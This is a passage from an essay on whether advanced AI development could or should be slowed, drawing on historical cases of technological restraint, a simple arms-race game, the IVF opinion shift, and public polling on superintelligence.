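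In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that the world doesn't work this way, and that people worried about AI had been far too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Early researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium on their own work and then drew up rules banning certain experiments.

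Economic forces can also be surprisingly weak even when nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, and bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

A determinist can reply that penicillin arrived anyway, which may be a good answer to someone who hopes to prevent AI for ever. But it doesn't help much with dates, since eleven years is a large error in a forecast. Grace criticises the habit of treating any temporary delay as no delay at all.

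Penicillin is also a poor guide to AI because it was delayed by neglect, and nobody is neglecting AI. Technologies that people deliberately stopped are a better comparison.

### Technologies that people slowed or refused

No one has credibly reported cloning a human being. According to Gallup's *Americans View Brave New World Cloning*, in 2002 only 8% of Americans favoured cloning that would result in a birth, and in 2003, 86% wanted it to be illegal. Grace points out that altering human reproduction might make countries more competitive, yet they have mostly avoided it without any explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But a country loses little by holding back here, because any advantage its rivals gained would take a generation to appear.

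Supersonic airliners were easy to give up because ordinary jets reached the same places a few hours later. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. The British and French Concorde flew until 2003, mainly across the Atlantic. Governments had unusual power over this technology because they paid to develop it and controlled the airspace.

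The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years from 1998, and many of its members later banned growing them. European shoppers had plenty of other food. These restrictions did not stop the technology. Farmers in the Americas kept planting the crops, and Europe imports some of the harvest as animal feed.

Nuclear power stations are expensive, take years to build and need licences, which gives opponents many chances to delay them. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany could do this because it had other sources of electricity, though some of them were worse for the climate.

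AI has some of the features that made these refusals possible. Like a nuclear power station, a large data centre is expensive and hard to hide, and it needs permits. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government could find and stop a huge training run more easily than it could find a secret cloning laboratory.

But a finished AI model is a set of files that thieves can copy, so refusing AI becomes much harder once somebody has built it. If AI does what forecasters expect, it will also have no substitute as good as ordinary jets were for supersonic ones, and a country that refused it could fall behind economically and militarily within a few years. None of these four technologies offered rivals such a large advantage so quickly. They are good evidence that people can refuse a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that rival powers would refuse one that offered a decisive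 advantage.

Arms control comes closer. Vox gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed during the Cold War not to station nuclear weapons in space. They agreed before either had done so, whereas the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons came only after countries had used such weapons. However, each country's ground-based missiles could already reach the other's cities, so neither gave up much.

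### Rivals who might not wait

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will build AI first. Grace uses simple games to show that this depends on how dangerous AI is. In one of them, two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If only one player builds it and the world survives, that player takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds it, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose everything. Your average gain or loss is then:

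| | Your rival builds | Your rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying its rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither gains by cheating. But in an ordinary arms race, each player gains by building, regardless of what the other does.

We can work out the same game for any chance of catastrophe, *p*. If your rival holds back, building gives you 9 − 20*p* on average, which is negative once *p* is above 45%. If your rival builds, you lose 1 + 10*p* on average by building and 10 by holding back, so building is better unless *p* is above 90%. Below 45%, building is better whatever your rival does, so the game is an ordinary arms race.

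The typical AI researcher in a survey Grace cites put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%, far below 45%. But this version of the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction were ten times worse, the payoff from building alone would be 9 − 110*p*, and holding back would be better whenever *p* was above about 8%, if the rival held back too. The game's payoffs are invented, so a government can't use them to decide what to do. But the game shows that "our rivals won't wait" isn't enough to justify racing, because whether they wait may depend on what we do.

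Rivals may also disagree about the risk. A government that puts it at 1% will race, and a more cautious one may then have to race as well. Each side would need a way to check on the other. Grace argues, more hopefully, that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China can get a joint slowdown by proposing one.

Grace quotes a more practical objection from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Byrnes also thought such attempts would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. His prediction about voters now looks wrong, since most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. President Trump has refused to slow down, which fits the prediction about politicians.

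Delaying AI could make it more dangerous. If laboratories stopped large training runs for two years while the computing power they could afford doubled each year, their first run after the pause could be four times as large as their last one before it. AI might then improve too suddenly for anyone to prepare. A pause that also limited chip production would reduce this problem, but it would be harder to agree on.

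### Whose consent would count

If people can choose whether to build advanced AI, there is still the question of who should decide. In 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked how much permission AI developers need from society before "irrevocably changing society". Vox points out that the inventors of the printing press and the telegraph did not ask for permission.

People have a stronger claim to a say in a decision when its effects on them could be very bad, hard to reverse and impossible to avoid. Being affected isn't enough by itself, or a baker would need permission from every other baker in town before opening a shop. People who dislike chatbots can choose not to use them, but everyone would have to live in a world that contains superintelligence.

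By that standard, people outside the United States should be asked too. Vox quotes the anthropologist Kathryn Denning on another decision that might affect everyone, whether to send messages to extraterrestrials. She asked why one scientist's opinion should matter more than that of a six-year-old girl in Namibia, who has just as much at stake. The two polls on superintelligence discussed below covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

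Many people also know too little about advanced AI to have a settled opinion. The researchers behind a 2008 survey on biotechnology wrote in The New Atlantis that American opinion was "thoroughly undefined" and that politicians who relied on it were fooling themselves or trying to fool others. Opinion on AI is probably similar, since the wording of survey questions easily changes the answers. But this is a stronger objection to polls than to giving people a say, because jurors and legislators can hear evidence before they decide. Experts know more about how AI works, but that doesn't tell them how much risk other people should accept.

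### In vitro fertilisation before and after 1978

People may also change their minds once a technology arrives. The standard example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The science writer Ronald Bailey reports in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* that a majority of Americans said in a 1969 Harris poll that producing "test tube babies" was against God's will. The American Medical Association called for a moratorium on research, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born on 25 July 1978. Within two weeks, Gallup found 60% of Americans in favour of the procedure. Kiefer (2003) adds in *Gallup Brain* that 53% were willing to use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child.

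If opinion can change that fast, asking beforehand might lead a society to reject something it would soon have welcomed. But the change may be smaller than it looks. Weber's *Pandora's Baby*, a review of a history of IVF, attributes both results to "the same poll", but one seems to be Harris's and the other Gallup's. In Weber's summary, the 1969 result also covered artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood. Gallup's question described a married couple who couldn't have a child any other way, perhaps the most sympathetic case.

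The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday, Louise* goes further, arguing that the public approved from the start and that people who talk of a turnaround are rewriting history. But the poll it cites was taken after the birth, so it can't show what people thought before. They may not have thought much about IVF. The sociologist Bernard Barber told a government ethics board that, until the birth was announced, concern about IVF was limited to "small and knowledgeable elites".

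Approval after the birth also came with conditions. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), which contains Barber's statement, also includes a Harris poll of 1,501 American women from August 1978. Of these women, 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children. But 63% would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available immediately. Many of the women thus liked the technology but wanted to wait, and many people now say something similar about superhuman AI.

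The best evidence of a real change is an Australian series, reported in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, in which support for IVF for infertile married couples rose modestly from an already high 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

Even if people came to accept IVF because it grew familiar, they might not come to accept AI in the same way. One healthy baby was reassuring, and a failure would have been a tragedy for one family, after which doctors could have stopped. People who fear superintelligence think its first serious failure could kill everyone. Later approval also isn't the same as consent, since a patient may be glad of an operation that the surgeon had no right to perform.

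### People who would lose by waiting

The decision also affects people who might die while waiting for AI to cure their illness. Some of Grace's examples of restraint probably led to deaths. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

The possible harm from delaying AI is much larger. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is the most it could do, a two-year delay would result in 120 million deaths, or 1.5% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI would save a million lives a year instead, the delay would only have to lower that chance by more than 0.025 points.

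So the argument about lost lives depends heavily on how much safer two more years would make AI, which nobody knows. The gain might be large if companies spent the time on safety research, but there might be none if they just waited.

A total also hides conflicts between people. Someone with a fatal illness could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy parent of young children would refuse. Superintelligence would arrive for both or neither, so a vote can't give them both what they want.

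### Asking the public about superintelligence

In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox reports that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Five questions included the argument that it would be better for the United States to build powerful AI than for China to, and a majority rejected it each time. For example, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China's, and 14% disagreed.

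The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64% two years later includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop it. That leaves about 34% who wanted to wait for proof. Some of the 63% in 2023 might also have chosen to wait if the question had offered that option, so 30% is probably a better estimate of how many people rejected superintelligence outright.

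People were less opposed to AI that matches experts than to AI that surpasses them. In the 2025 survey, 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 40% wanted to wait until it was safe and controllable. A poll about "advanced AI" that doesn't separate the two could therefore be misleading.

The Future of Life Institute published the survey alongside its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In the statement, the institute calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 15,000 people soon signed, including Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the former national security official Susan Rice and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in the institute's *Prominent scientists,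 faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence* that the public needed "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future.

None of the chief executives of the leading American AI companies signed, though all were invited, according to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but that statement didn't ask them to stop anything.

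Requiring public buy-in goes further than requiring safety. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 30% who never want it might still object. But the short statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public has to agree. Suppose that 45% of people were in favour, 25% were against and 30% had no opinion. A government that allowed superintelligence unless most people objected would let companies go ahead, while one that required majority support would not. When so many people are undecided, the default rule can matter more than public opinion.

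### What forecasters could add

Someone could accept that AI is a choice and that the public should have a say in it, and still deny that forecasters have to ask the public. Predicting what will happen and finding out what people want are different jobs, and a group that did both might let its hopes affect the dates it predicts.

Climate scientists publish separate projections for different levels of emissions, so that readers can see what depends on human decisions. AI forecasters could do the same by publishing forecasts with and without a slowdown in AI development. They could also split the probability they give to "never" into the chance that advanced AI is impossible and the chance that people decide not to build it.
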